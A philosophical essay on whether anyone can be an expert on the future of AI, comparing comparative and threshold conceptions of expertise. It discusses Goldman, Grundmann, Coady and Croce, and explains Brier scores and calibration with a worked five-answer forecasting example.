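# Can anyone be an expert on the future of AI if every forecaster does poorly? Comparative and threshold conceptions of expertise

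## What an expert is, and why poor forecasts of AI raise the question

In ordinary usage, an expert is someone who knows much more about a subject than most people do and whose judgments about it are usually right. In most fields, people who meet the first condition also meet the second. A cardiologist, for example, knows more about hearts than nearly everyone else and is usually right about them. But in a field where everyone does badly, the best-informed person may know far more than the public and still be wrong more often than right.

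Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is an expert. On the comparative conception, an expert is someone significantly better informed or more reliable in a domain than most people, so being far ahead is enough. On the threshold conception, an expert must reach some absolute level of knowledge or reliability, however others perform. Some philosophers hold a combined conception, which requires both. The dispute matters in practice to anyone deciding whose forecasts of artificial intelligence to listen to.

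### Knowledge, skill and reputation

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman's paper *Experts* (2001) is about how laypeople can choose between cognitive experts who disagree. Cognitive experts have superior knowledge in some domain and can produce new knowledge in answer to new questions. Goldman sets aside the large class of experts who are unusually accomplished at a skill, such as violinists, billiards players and textile designers, whom later writers call performative experts. Thomas Grundmann, in a handbook chapter also called *Experts*, distinguishes the two kinds by what they produce. Carpenters competently build tables and strikers competently score goals, while cognitive experts competently produce judgments. Goldman admits that the distinction is rough, because intellectual work takes know-how too.

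A forecaster's expertise is cognitive. People who build AI systems may have both kinds of expertise, but being able to build a language model does not by itself show that they can judge what such models will do in five years.

Goldman's requirement that an expert can handle new questions is important for forecasting, where nearly every question is new. An expert needs more than a large number of true answers learned from others. Grundmann gives the example of Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a close friend, a world-famous mathematician, who immediately answers anything Max asks. Max can give the true answer to almost any mathematical question, but he is clearly not an expert in mathematics because he cannot do any of it himself. Someone who repeats the figures from a forecasting website is in much the same position.

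Knowing the answers in a field is also different from knowing its arguments. Goldman calls the questions that researchers mainly want to settle primary questions. Secondary questions concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense has unusually extensive knowledge of both, but Goldman concedes that people who know only about the secondary questions can be called experts in a weak sense. A scholar who has read every argument about when machines will match human abilities, and can report who holds which view and why, may be an expert in this weak sense even if the scholar's own forecast turns out to be decades off.

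Having a reputation for expertise is different from being an expert. For Goldman, a reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, whether or not the belief is true. Grundmann argues that reputation is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise, since a genius may go unrecognized and a charlatan may be widely believed. In a survey article, Anna-Maria Asunta Eder and Peter Brössel make the related point that if reputation were enough to make someone an expert, it would be self-contradictory to call a well-regarded quack a fake (Eder and Brössel, in *Experts*). So when a newspaper introduces someone as an AI expert, it gives evidence of a reputation. The comparative and threshold conceptions are rival accounts of what would make the description true.

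### Expert in what, and when

Eder and Brössel note that the literature ties expertise to a domain and a time, and for AI both have to be fairly specific. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* concerns a 2022 contest in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI. Some were domain experts, who knew a subject such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually on geopolitics. The future of AI is a separate domain, and neither a machine-learning researcher's knowledge of how AI systems work nor a superforecaster's practice at putting probabilities on events guarantees competence in it.

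Even that domain may be too broad, because a person could be good at predicting next year's scores on a mathematics test for language models but bad at predicting when machines will do most human jobs.

Grundmann illustrates the role of time with the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who was an expert in his day although he did not know that the earth goes around the sun, as every high-school student now does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) uses weather forecasting to show that a method's reliability must be stated for a particular time. Forecasts have improved, so a belief based on one is more likely to be true today than it was twenty years ago. A judgment about AI forecasters likewise applies to a particular period and to the questions people asked then.

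### What reliability means

The simplest case is outright belief, which means taking a claim to be true. A person's reliability in a domain is then the share of their beliefs about it that are true. Philosophers who think a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process must say how high that share has to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, the required level is vague but must be above 50%, and presumably well above it.

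A person can score almost perfectly on this simple measure by suspending judgment (believing neither a claim nor its denial) on all but the easiest questions. Grundmann denies that such a person is an expert, because an expert must be able to answer many questions and answer them reliably.

A good record can also be due to luck. In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Jeffrey Dunn imagines a professor who, on a given day, lies to every odd-numbered student who asks a question and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor. All the beliefs she got from the professor are true, but her way of getting them is unreliable because she could easily have come at another moment. Reliability in this sense depends on what would happen in similar circumstances as well as what did happen, so a forecaster's past record is evidence of reliability,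 but sometimes weak evidence.

Forecasters, however, often give a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A forecast of 70% is not true or false in the way that "it will happen" is. What one can measure is how close the probability came to the outcome, and the usual measure goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who wanted a fair way to grade predictions of rain. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gave 70% to something that then happened, the score is

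(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.49. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all the questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared gaps for all of them, and the worst possible score becomes 2. A person who gives 20% to each of five answers scores (0.2 − 1)² for the right one and 0.2² for each of the four wrong ones, for a total of 0.80. Brier's original formula sums the gaps this way, so on a yes-or-no question it gives exactly twice the simpler score. Two published Brier scores are therefore comparable only if both use the same version.

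Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought, and squaring the gap achieves this. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. If the score were just the plain gap, she would expect an average of 0.42 if she reported 70% and only 0.30 if she reported 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate. With squared gaps, she would expect 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

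Dunn nevertheless argues that closeness to the truth is the wrong measure of reliability for probabilities. The alternative is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims she gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities.

One of Dunn's examples involves two birdwatchers' rules. The first gives a 70% probability to a cardinal whenever there is a red patch in a tree, and a cardinal is there 70% of the time. The second gives a 60% probability to a blue jay whenever there is a blue patch, although a blue jay is there 95% of the time. The cardinal rule's probability is exactly right, and its average Brier score is 0.21. The blue-jay rule's probability is far too low, yet its score is better, at 0.17, because blue patches indicate blue jays much more reliably than red patches indicate cardinals.

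The example does show that a Brier score depends on both how well a forecaster uses the evidence and how much the evidence reveals. The cardinal rule's score of 0.21 is entirely due to red patches being weak evidence. Of the blue-jay rule's 0.17, about 0.12 comes from giving 60% when 95% was right. So a poor average score in a hard domain doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasters are bad at their work.

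But calibration alone doesn't give a layperson what they mainly want from an expert. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier similarly observed that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. For someone who wants to know what will happen, reliability is better defined as closeness to the outcome, though that closeness depends partly on how predictable the domain is.

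### Forty right answers in a hundred

An artificial case shows exactly where the comparative and threshold conceptions disagree. Suppose that every question in a domain has five possible answers, only one of them right, and that everyone answers the same 100 questions. Most people get 20 right, which is what blind guessing would yield. The best forecaster gets 40. Suppose also that the difference is due to skill, so another 100 questions would give roughly the same results.

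On the comparative conception this forecaster is an expert, because she gets twice as many questions right as most people do and nobody does better. But if an expert must be right more often than wrong, as one threshold conception requires, she is not an expert, because she is wrong on 60 questions in 100. Neither is anyone else, so the domain has no experts. The combined conception, which both Goldman and Grundmann hold in some form, gives the same result with the same threshold. Grundmann has this kind of case in mind when he warns that a person can be more competent than an extremely incompetent majority and still be less than 50% reliable.

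The two sides can accept the same numbers and agree that the forecaster has real skill but is mostly wrong. "Right more often than wrong" is also only one possible absolute standard. It is demanding when a question has five possible answers but weak for yes-or-no questions, where a coin toss is right half the time.

Forecasting AI looks like a real case of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters have underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, which also covered subjects other than AI, did better than educated members of the public but failed to beat simple rules such as "nothing will change".

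### Who counts as an expert, and how far to rely on one

Suppose the best forecaster in the five-answer example picks answer C on a new question. How a layperson should respond is a separate issue from whether she is an expert. He could believe outright that the answer is C, or he could raise his credence in C from 20% to 40%, her success rate, without believing it. He could also suspend judgment about whether C is right, even if he now thinks it more likely than before. Deference means letting another person's opinion settle or shift one's own because that person holds it. It covers both the outright belief and the change in credence, but a reason for one may not be a reason for the other.

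Philosophers often separate the question of what an expert is from the question of when to rely on one. Eder and Brössel describe what experts are and how to recognize them, and leave the question of when to rely on them to a separate article. Grundmann also distinguishes these questions but ties them closely together. He thinks it is part of the meaning of "expert" that a layperson who recognizes someone as an expert is justified in deferring to her judgment, whatever other reasons the layperson has. His definition therefore includes an absolute standard, because if experts are people to whom one should defer, someone who is usually wrong can hardly be an expert.

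Someone who holds the comparative conception can call the forecaster with 40 right answers an expert, but must then accept that "she is an expert" doesn't automatically imply "I should believe what she says". If a defender of the threshold conception says she isn't an expert, he still has to explain how a layperson should treat her answer, which is twice as likely to be right as the layperson's own.

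## The comparative view: experts are better informed than most people

Although Goldman holds a combined view, in later work he also stated a purely comparative one, under the label TL1 (for "truth-linked"). According to TL1, a person is an expert in a domain if and only if she has more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about it than most people do. TL1 sets no minimum number of true beliefs.

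The philosopher David Coady defends a definition of this kind. In his 2012 book *What to Believe Now*, quoted in a review by Andrew Alexandra (2014), he says that an expert on a subject has "a significantly greater store of accurate information about it than most people". Coady considers adding an absolute minimum, as Goldman does, but decides against it. Michel Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, quotes his view that people who are significantly better informed than most of their community are experts "whether or not they are well-informed from a God's-eye point of view". On this view, people can be experts even if they have grasped hardly any of the truth about their subject.

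### What to compare

Coady's definition, unlike TL1, doesn't require experts to have fewer false beliefs than other people. Croce agrees, because people who take no interest in a subject form few beliefs about it and so make few mistakes. He gives the example of a herbalist who suspends judgment on every question about an experimental cancer treatment. She has no false beliefs about the treatment, while the oncologists testing it may well have some. Yet anyone with a question about it should ask the oncologists. Similarly, a researcher who has published predictions about fifty AI milestones has probably been wrong more often than someone who has never thought about any of them.

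But if only true beliefs count, gullible people can qualify as experts. Grundmann imagines a community where most people are skeptical about some subject and Ben believes whatever he hears. Ben may end up with more true beliefs than the skeptics, who sometimes reject truths along with falsehoods, but that doesn't make him more competent.

These are problems with counting beliefs, and a defender of the comparative view can avoid them by comparing something else. Grundmann, for example, compares people's ability to answer many questions reliably. The problems don't arise in the five-answer example, where everyone answers the same 100 questions and each extra right answer means one fewer wrong answer.

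Croce would compare understanding instead. His example is Denny, a ski instructor who memorizes the answers to all 10,000 possible questions on a physiology exam. Denny has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, but he has no idea how they fit together, so Croce concludes that he isn't an expert. Grundmann replies that experts don't always need understanding. The mathematician Ramanujan found correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them, and Grundmann thinks he was an expert who didn't understand why his solutions were right. Eder and Brössel doubt that Ramanujan lacked understanding, since his insights look to them like a typical case of grasping a subject.

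The choice between these measures also matters for forecasting, because a person could predict the course of AI fairly well by extending trend lines she can't explain.

### The argument from what experts are for

Coady argues from the role experts play that expertise requires no absolute minimum of knowledge. He thinks of an expert as someone laypeople can go to for accurate answers to their questions. A person who is much better informed than those around her can play this role for them, even if she knows little by some higher standard.

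Croce illustrates the point with Emma, a young member of a closed-minded community led by a charismatic faith healer who pretends to cure the sick with spiritual powers. Emma reads an introductory medical textbook, watches his treatments carefully and challenges what he says. Reading one textbook doesn't make anyone an expert in medicine by an absolute standard like Goldman's. But Emma can give the other members true beliefs about medicine that they lack, and Croce says that if they noticed this, they would treat her as an expert and disregard the healer. Emma counts as an expert if experts are people who can help laypeople in this way.

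However, Emma is an imperfect model for the forecaster in the five-answer example. Emma knows little, but most of what she learned from the textbook is presumably true, so her neighbors can believe her answers. The forecaster's answers are wrong 60 times in 100. Even if Emma's case shows that an expert can know little, it doesn't show that an expert can be wrong most of the time.

Coady's argument applies to the forecaster only if "accurate answers" means "answers more accurate than laypeople would otherwise have". This is not an unreasonable reading, since a person who must bet on one of five outcomes doubles his chance of winning by asking her. But most people hope for more than better odds when they take a question to an expert.

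Croce accepts Coady's conclusion only if helping laypeople is what makes someone an expert, and he rejects that condition for two reasons. First, it counts too many people as experts. A grandmother with a vague, basic knowledge of zoology can teach her grandson how fish breathe. Croce calls her an epistemic authority for the boy, but she knows no more about fish than most adults do, and nobody would call her an expert on them. Second, some experts can't help laypeople. In his example, a chemist who makes important discoveries is plainly an expert in chemistry, even though she works in isolation and is bad at explaining things.

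The grandmother example is a problem for Coady's argument in particular. If being able to help is enough to make someone an expert, then she needs to know more than the person asking, but not more than most people. So the argument from helping, by itself, supports a weaker condition than the one Coady defends.

Croce himself defines an expert in terms of research, as someone able to contribute to progress in a domain. He says this requires understanding the domain better than most people do, together with qualities such as thoroughness, curiosity, creativity and perseverance. By this definition the isolated chemist is an expert, but the grandmother isn't, and neither is Emma unless she can do more than pass on what she has read.

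Croce doesn't say how good an expert's understanding must be in absolute terms, so this condition also looks comparative, but he probably assumes some minimum. He says that experts advance a field by giving true answers to its disputed questions, and someone who never got one right could hardly do that. He also remarks in a footnote that expertise arguably requires a higher threshold of reliability than epistemic authority does. The forecaster with 40 right answers might satisfy his definition if her successes, or her methods, helped other people forecast better.

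The research definition has its own critics. Grundmann points out that there are experts on the origin and quality of wine, which isn't a science, and that mathematicians have helped biology make enormous progress without being experts in it. Eder and Brössel ask whether most doctors, engineers and architects would not count as experts, since they use science but typically don't add to it. Someone persuaded by these objections might go back to defining experts by the help they give, but would then have to explain why the grandmother doesn't count.

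### How much better an expert must be

TL1 requires an expert to do better than most people but doesn't say by how much. Eder and Brössel object that this standard is too easy to meet. An educated adult in a population with many children knows more than most people about many things. If doing better than most people were enough, about 49% of the population would plausibly be experts in many domains, since anyone a little above the middle would qualify.

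Coady's word "significantly" is meant to keep such people out, but it can mean two things. It could refer to the size of the gap between the expert and most people. The philosopher Iskra Fileva gives an example in *What Do Experts Know?* of why a large gap isn't sufficient. Most people have never studied chemistry at college and know almost none, so a student who has taken one college course likely knows more than most people, and may even know ten times as much. But not every student who has taken one course is a chemistry expert.

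"Significantly" could instead refer to rank. Fileva suggests that one might get around the chemistry example by requiring a very high percentile, perhaps the 99.99th, which leaves one person in 10,000. This excludes the student, because so many other people have taken the same course. But a strict percentile rule has the odd result that a country that trained ten times as many first-rate chemists without growing in population would have exactly as many chemistry experts as before. And if nearly everyone gets 20 questions right and one person reliably gets 21, she ranks first, but her advantage is so small that it would be strange to call her an expert.

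A sensible comparative view therefore needs both a large gap and a fairly high rank. No exact figure for either seems right, but the absolute standards that philosophers propose are vague as well.

*Who's the Best?* (2014), a paper in applied psychology, argues that expertise is a continuum and that the experts are simply the best performers. "Expert" then works rather like "tall", in that people differ by degree and where to start using the word is a matter of convenience. The paper opposes a threshold view, which it finds both in dictionaries and in psychological research on expert performance. On that view, an expert is someone who, after enough training and experience, can do the tasks of a domain above some threshold level.

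Coady still has to know what the truth is, even though he dismisses the God's-eye point of view, because being better informed means having more of the truth. Croce points out in a footnote that it can be as hard to find out who has more true beliefs than most people as to find out who has a large number of them. Nobody can yet check a forecast about AI in 2040.

*Who's the Best?* treats a judge as a measuring instrument, like a thermometer. A good instrument discriminates, giving different readings for different things. It is also consistent, giving the same reading for the same thing each time, and valid, meaning its readings are correct. Validity is usually hard to establish because it requires known right answers, but researchers can observe discrimination and consistency without them. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index combines these two into a single measure of expert judgment.

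An index of discrimination and consistency would let someone compare AI forecasters today without waiting until 2040. But a person can score well on it and still have no idea what will happen. Someone who predicted the date of each AI milestone by counting the letters in its name would give different dates for different milestones, and the same date whenever asked again about the same one. The index can expose a forecaster whose answers change at random, but it can't show that a consistent forecaster is better informed than the public.

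### Better than whom

Any comparative definition of expertise has to say whom the expert is better than. Goldman asks whether the comparison is with everyone in the world throughout history, or only with people in the expert's own society or lifetime. He thinks the best physician of the eighth century was plausibly a medical expert for his period, although that physician had many more false beliefs about medicine than an average physician has now. Goldman doesn't think the question has a clear-cut answer. In his view, speakers choose a comparison group to suit the conversation, and someone who talks about an eighth-century physician is probably comparing him with other eighth-century physicians.

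Cases from history are among the best evidence for the comparative view. In *Expertise and Cognition*, Jamie Carlin Watson observes that Copernicus and Newton seem to be obvious experts, although physicists now think that a substantial portion of their beliefs were false. Watson points out that the truths of physics haven't changed, so if their beliefs would fall short of a minimum standard of true belief today, they also fell short of it in their own day. The comparative view can still explain Newton's expertise, because he knew far more physics than his contemporaries, even though he knew less than today's physicists.

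Intuitions about such cases differ. Fileva says that Democritus, the ancient Greek philosopher who held that everything is made of atoms, may have had more true beliefs about matter than any of his contemporaries, but that it doesn't follow that he was an expert on it. An AI forecaster who knows more than anyone else in a field where nobody knows much is in a similar position, so people who agree with Fileva about Democritus will probably also be reluctant to call the forecaster an expert.

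In *Expertise Explained*, Rogelio Miranda Vilchis (2025) defends the comparative view by specifying the group with which an expert is compared. For example, a high-school student in Beijing who has learned to write more than 3,000 Chinese characters is an expert in Chinese calligraphy in Europe but an ordinary student in China. Miranda Vilchis sees no contradiction, because being an expert relative to Europeans and being one relative to the Chinese are different properties. Both are objective because they depend on how well people write, not on what anyone thinks of them. Similarly, Newton was a seventeenth-century expert in physics and would still be a seventeenth-century expert if he visited the present, even though he isn't an expert by present standards.

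This makes the comparative view consistent, but it also makes expertise very common, since almost anyone is an expert relative to some group. Fileva mentions a layperson who has read a few books on cosmology and can overrule her relatives on the subject, and calls her the "expert" in her household, in quotation marks, but denies that she is an expert in cosmology. A defender of the comparative view who accepts Emma as an expert has to explain why a community led by a faith healer is a suitable comparison group and a household isn't.

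Eder and Brössel report another objection from Watson. Suppose a disaster killed all the laypeople in some domain and spared the experts. Intuitively, most of the survivors would still be experts. But if a population of a million includes 1,000 cardiologists and only they survive, about half of them no longer know more about hearts than most people alive. On the comparative view, that half would lose their expertise without forgetting anything.

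Miranda Vilchis could answer that the cardiologists are still experts relative to the population before the disaster. Another possible answer is to compare experts with ordinary untrained adults, whether or not any are left. Either answer gives the intuitive result, but both measure the survivors against a fixed level of knowledge that does not depend on how well the people now alive perform. That is already a kind of absolute standard, though a low one, so anyone who adopts it has moved some way toward the threshold conception.

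### Applying the view to AI forecasters

Coady speaks of a store of accurate information, which fits expertise on the history of Rome better than expertise on the future of AI. A person can know a great deal about AI systems and their history but has no store of facts about 2040. For forecasting, it makes more sense to ask whether someone's predictions are significantly more accurate than most people's. Since the comparison is only with other people, a forecaster can qualify as an expert even if a simple rule such as "the trend continues" would have been more accurate.

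The future of AI may be too broad a subject to have experts, even on Coady's own definition. Coady denies that there can be moral experts because he thinks morality is too vast and amorphous for anyone to be significantly better informed about it than most people. He says the same about science as a whole. His reasoning might also apply to the future of AI, which covers everything from test scores to employment and war and is arguably vast and amorphous too. Alexandra replies that history, geography and law are also vast and amorphous, yet they certainly have experts. If he's right, breadth alone doesn't rule out expertise about AI's future, though a forecaster would still need to be much better informed than most people about a good part of the subject.

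Whether a forecaster is well ahead depends on the comparison group. Suppose that in the five-answer example most members of the public get 20 questions right, people who follow AI closely get 36, and the best forecaster gets 40. The forecaster has twice the public's score but is only four questions ahead of the informed group. Coady compares experts with most people in their community. This would normally mean the whole society, so the forecaster would be an expert. But the people who get 36 right would then presumably be experts too, if there aren't too many of them. If we want "expert" to distinguish the forecaster from other people who follow AI, we have to compare her with them, and her lead over them may be too small to count as significant.

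Experts should also be compared with people who made their predictions at the same time. A newspaper reader today knows how the AI systems of the past ten years turned out, and even the best forecaster of ten years ago didn't know that. This hindsight doesn't show that the reader is better at forecasting.

Suppose a successful forecaster publishes her predictions and the public starts to copy them. Most people now get 40 questions right, just as she does, so on a simple comparison she is no longer an expert. The comparison should therefore cover only what people can work out for themselves. Eder and Brössel apply the same rule to track records. They say a track record should list only what a person achieved independently of others, because nobody acquires Einstein's record by adopting his beliefs.

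## The threshold view: experts must be reliable by an absolute standard

On a comparative definition, a person can become an expert because everyone else is ignorant. Goldman objects that someone who knows more than ignorant people may still know very little. He imagines a subject about which the vast majority of people are full of false beliefs, and a man named Jones who does slightly better because he avoids a few common errors. Goldman denies that Jones is an expert, because an expert must have "a substantial body of truths" about the subject, however little other people know.

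Jones isn't a good test of the comparative view, though, because he both knows little and knows only slightly more than others, while Coady already requires an expert to know "significantly" more. A better test would be someone who knows far more than others but still knows little.

Goldman later gave an example closer to this. An astronomer has just discovered a planet in a distant galaxy, and almost nobody else knows that it exists. She has three beliefs about it, all true. She knows more about the planet than nearly everyone, so she would count as an expert on it even under a very strict percentile rule, but Goldman doubts that it is reasonable to call her one. Coady could reply that three truths aren't a *significantly* greater store of information than none. But when everyone else knows nothing, requiring a lead of fifty truths is the same as requiring fifty truths, so this reply would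 commit Coady to an absolute minimum.

Goldman's own solution is a definition, TL2, with two conditions. Condition A is that the person meets the comparative definition, TL1. Condition B is that the person has a very substantial number of true beliefs about the domain in absolute terms. Goldman admits that he doesn't know how to make Condition B precise.

### How much an expert knows and how often she is right

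Condition B concerns how much an expert knows, not how often she must be right. The astronomer has never been wrong about her planet and fails the condition only because she has so few beliefs about it.

The best forecaster in the five-answer example has the opposite problem. Suppose everyone answers 1,000 questions instead of 100. She gets about 400 right, and most people get about 200. She has more true beliefs than most people and fewer false ones, and 400 true beliefs is plausibly a very substantial number. She is therefore an expert under TL2, even though about 600 of her answers are wrong.

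Goldman would probably not welcome this result. He thinks people consult experts to learn true answers to their questions, and that trusting experts makes sense if it is reasonably likely to give them the truth. When he considers dropping condition A and keeping only an absolute standard, he requires experts to meet a high threshold for avoiding errors as well as the one for true beliefs. The forecaster would not meet the threshold for avoiding errors.

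Grundmann's threshold applies to her more directly, because it concerns reliability. He first considers a definition, VA3, on which an expert is someone more competent in a domain than the majority. VA3 would count someone as an expert who is usually wrong but slightly more competent than a very incompetent majority. This conflicts with Grundmann's view that laypeople are justified in deferring to anyone they recognize as an expert, so his next definition, VA4, adds that an expert must be "sufficiently competent".

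Grundmann goes beyond VA4 because it would count Max, who gets all his mathematics from a friend, as an expert. In his final definition, an expert has more evidence about the domain than most people, reasons from it better than they do, and is sufficiently competent as a result. The forecaster could easily meet the first two conditions, so only the competence threshold excludes her.

Grundmann mentions 50% only as an example, and it is a strange figure for yes-or-no questions. Someone who is reliably right on 40% of those is a useful guide, because the opposite of what she says is right 60% of the time. If a question has five possible answers and she says "C", rejecting C still leaves four others, and C can still be the best single guess. So a forecaster can be usually wrong and still be the best available guide, but only on questions with more than two possible answers. Many questions about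 AI are like this, such as what year machines will first be able to do some job.

Grundmann's argument depends on its premise about deference. He admits that this premise is controversial, because some philosophers think an expert's opinion is just weighty evidence. Goldman's examples don't depend on the premise, but they support requiring a minimum amount of knowledge more clearly than requiring a minimum success rate.

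### Absolute standards without a comparison

If experts must meet an absolute standard, why must they also be better than most people? Goldman suggests that nearly all native speakers of English could be experts on English, even though few are markedly better at it than the rest. He thinks the word "expert" is so fluid that speakers may use a comparative standard in some contexts and an absolute one in others. Eder and Brössel mention another possible case, a domain in which nothing remains to be discovered and everyone understands all of it. Perhaps everyone would then be an expert, which neither the comparative nor the combined conception allows.

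It's hard to find anyone who defines expertise purely by an absolute standard of reliability. Grundmann correctly names the sociologist Harry Collins as an opponent of the comparative condition. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), Collins observes that people in England don't consider fluent English an expertise, while in France it is a valuable skill. Miranda Vilchis would conclude that a fluent speaker is an expert relative to the French but not relative to the English. Collins concludes that fluency is an expertise in both countries, and that the English overlook it because they all have it.

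But Collins (2018) doesn't require experts to be reliable either. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* defines an expert as someone who has been socialized into a group of specialists and has absorbed their largely unspoken knowledge. He counts astrology as a specialty, along with predicting unemployment and inflation using economic models, whose value is fiercely disputed.

Collins tests for expertise with an "imitation game", in which a judge from the field questions a real expert and a pretender and compares their answers. He took a similar test himself after studying gravitational-wave physicists since 1972 without doing any of their physics. He answered technical questions better than a real physicist did. By this standard, someone who had spent years among AI forecasters and could talk as they do would be an expert in AI forecasting, even if none of the group's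 forecasts ever came true.

Collins has good reason not to require that experts be right. He wants to study experts who disagree, and with that requirement he would first have to settle their disputes. But a layperson who wants to know what will happen has to care whether experts are right, so it helps to distinguish expertise about a field from expertise about what the field tries to predict. An astrologer may be an expert on the doctrines of astrology without being an expert on what will happen to people born in May. Similarly, someone can be an expert on the methods and disputes of AI forecasting without being an expert on the future of AI.

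*What is an expert?* offers another non-comparative definition, which treats this kind of expertise as the capacity to give strong justifications for a range of claims in a domain. This definition is closer to what a layperson wants, but a forecaster can justify a prediction well and still be wrong.

Moral philosophy offers the nearest thing to a purely absolute standard of reliability. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey quotes Michael Cholbi's description of a moral expert as someone who gives correct moral advice very reliably, though not infallibly. The description does not require the expert to give better advice than other people, so everyone in a sufficiently wise society could qualify.

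For the best AI forecasters, it makes little difference whether experts must only meet an absolute standard or must also be ahead of most people. They are already ahead of most people, so either way, whether they count as experts depends on whether they meet the absolute standard.

### Domains with no experts

If experts must meet an absolute standard of reliability, a domain may have no experts, even when some people are much better at it than others. But this result depends on how the domain is defined. Goldman notes that weather forecasts are quite accurate one or two days ahead but not eight days ahead. If the threshold lies between those levels of accuracy, meteorologists are experts on tomorrow's weather, but nobody is an expert on the weather eight days from now.

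Goldman also says that economists' limited success at predicting economic developments has little bearing on the rest of their expertise. Similarly, even if nobody is an expert on what AI will be like in 2040, machine-learning researchers can still be experts on how present systems work.

Lackey describes another argument for the same conclusion, based on disagreement, which generalizes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's argument about morality. Suppose that expertise requires knowledge, and that two supposed experts disagree, each regarding the other as just as likely as herself to be mistaken. Neither has any reason to prefer her own belief, so keeping it would be irrational, and an irrational belief isn't knowledge. If this happens throughout a domain, the supposed experts lack the knowledge that expertise requires. The argument implies that there are no experts in religion, politics or philosophy.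 This would follow even if expertise required only justified belief, since an irrational belief isn't justified either.

One of Lackey's two replies is that people who disagree about whether abortion is wrong mostly agree about which issues are relevant, such as whether a fetus is a person, so they may still have expert knowledge of the secondary questions. But that is expertise only in Goldman's weak sense, and it doesn't help someone who wants to know when machines will do most jobs.

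The other reply is that expertise may require reliable testimony rather than knowledge. A very modest doctor might doubt her own diagnoses too much to believe them, although they are nearly always right. And in a dispute between two camps, one may be right and give reliable answers.

This second reply is a good one, and it shows that disagreement and unreliability are different problems, though they are connected. If forecasters divide evenly between two incompatible answers, at most half of them are right, and if they divide evenly among five, at most a fifth are. When they split like this repeatedly, their average reliability must be low, even if one of them is nearly always right.

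Agreement among forecasters gives no comparable guarantee, because they may all be wrong. Ferreira Filho argues in *Outlines for a Metatheory of Expertise from the Veritistic Approach* that people who infer from disagreement that there are no experts should explain how agreement would show that there are some, since they seem to be confusing consensus with truth.

Ferreira Filho also objects that if a domain had no experts, the people we call experts in it would be no better off than laypeople, which he thinks is obviously false. But on the threshold conception, a lack of experts doesn't imply this, as the five-answer example shows.

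A case in Watson's *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025) suggests another way to resist the argument from disagreement. An official British committee recommended against COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15, while the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. Watson thinks laypeople should have suspended judgment about the vaccine's safety for these children until the experts settled the question. But the experts didn't lose their authority in general, because it would still have been wrong to let anti-vaccine campaigners break the tie.

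This is convincing for vaccines because the two bodies agreed about much else, including how vaccines work. It's less convincing for people who disagree about AI in 2040. They may have authority on present systems, but they have no settled answers about 2040.

The argument also fits outright beliefs better than it fits forecasts. If one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and another gives it 60%, they disagree, but neither claims to know whether it will happen. Showing that they lack knowledge doesn't settle whether either is an expert, because that depends on how well their probabilities match what happens.

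### Where to put the threshold

Goldman concedes that setting the threshold involves "great vagueness." Eder and Brössel ask how much of all possible knowledge about physics a person must have to qualify as an expert in it, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure that.

The share of answers a forecaster gets right is easier to measure, but it depends on which questions are counted. Suppose we add 100 easy questions to the five-answer example, and everyone gets them all right. The best forecaster now has 140 right answers out of 200, or 70%, and most people have 120, or 60%. Everyone is now right more often than wrong, although nobody has learned anything and the best forecaster's lead is still 20 questions. So a claim that nobody is reliable about AI means little unless we know which questions it covers.

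The result also depends on the form of the answers. If the forecaster gives a 40% probability to each answer she would have picked, she is well calibrated and so meets an absolute standard. But a person who knows nothing and gives 20% to every answer is also well calibrated, so a threshold for probabilities must require more than calibration.

### Newton and the standards of his time

Watson's point that Copernicus and Newton had many false beliefs is an objection to any absolute standard of truth. In a passage from his 2021 book that Ferreira Filho quotes, Watson adds that today's physics may be overturned just as Newton's was, in which case today's physicists would turn out, by such a standard, not to have been experts.

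The seriousness of this objection depends on the kind of threshold. Condition B of TL2 requires only a very substantial number of true beliefs, which Newton may have had even if most of what he believed about physics was false. The objection is more damaging to a standard that requires most of an expert's beliefs to be true. Such a standard also treats a nearly correct belief like any other false one, though Newton's laws are accurate enough that engineers still use them.

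Ferreira Filho accepts that historical figures who fell short of the truth weren't experts, though people thought they were. He suggests that a truth-based definition might describe an ideal for supposed experts to aim at. This is consistent, but if even Newton doesn't meet the ideal, it can't help us much in deciding which AI forecasters to take seriously.

A less drastic solution is to make the threshold relative to a period. Eder and Brössel attribute this proposal to Watson and say that Newton and Copernicus passed the threshold of their time. But in *Expertise and Cognition*, Watson rejects applying it to truth-based definitions, because the truths of physics haven't changed.

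But a standard can change even if the truths don't. If the standard for 1700 depends on how much other people knew in 1700, then Newton passes because he knew much more than they did, and the threshold view becomes the same as the comparative view.

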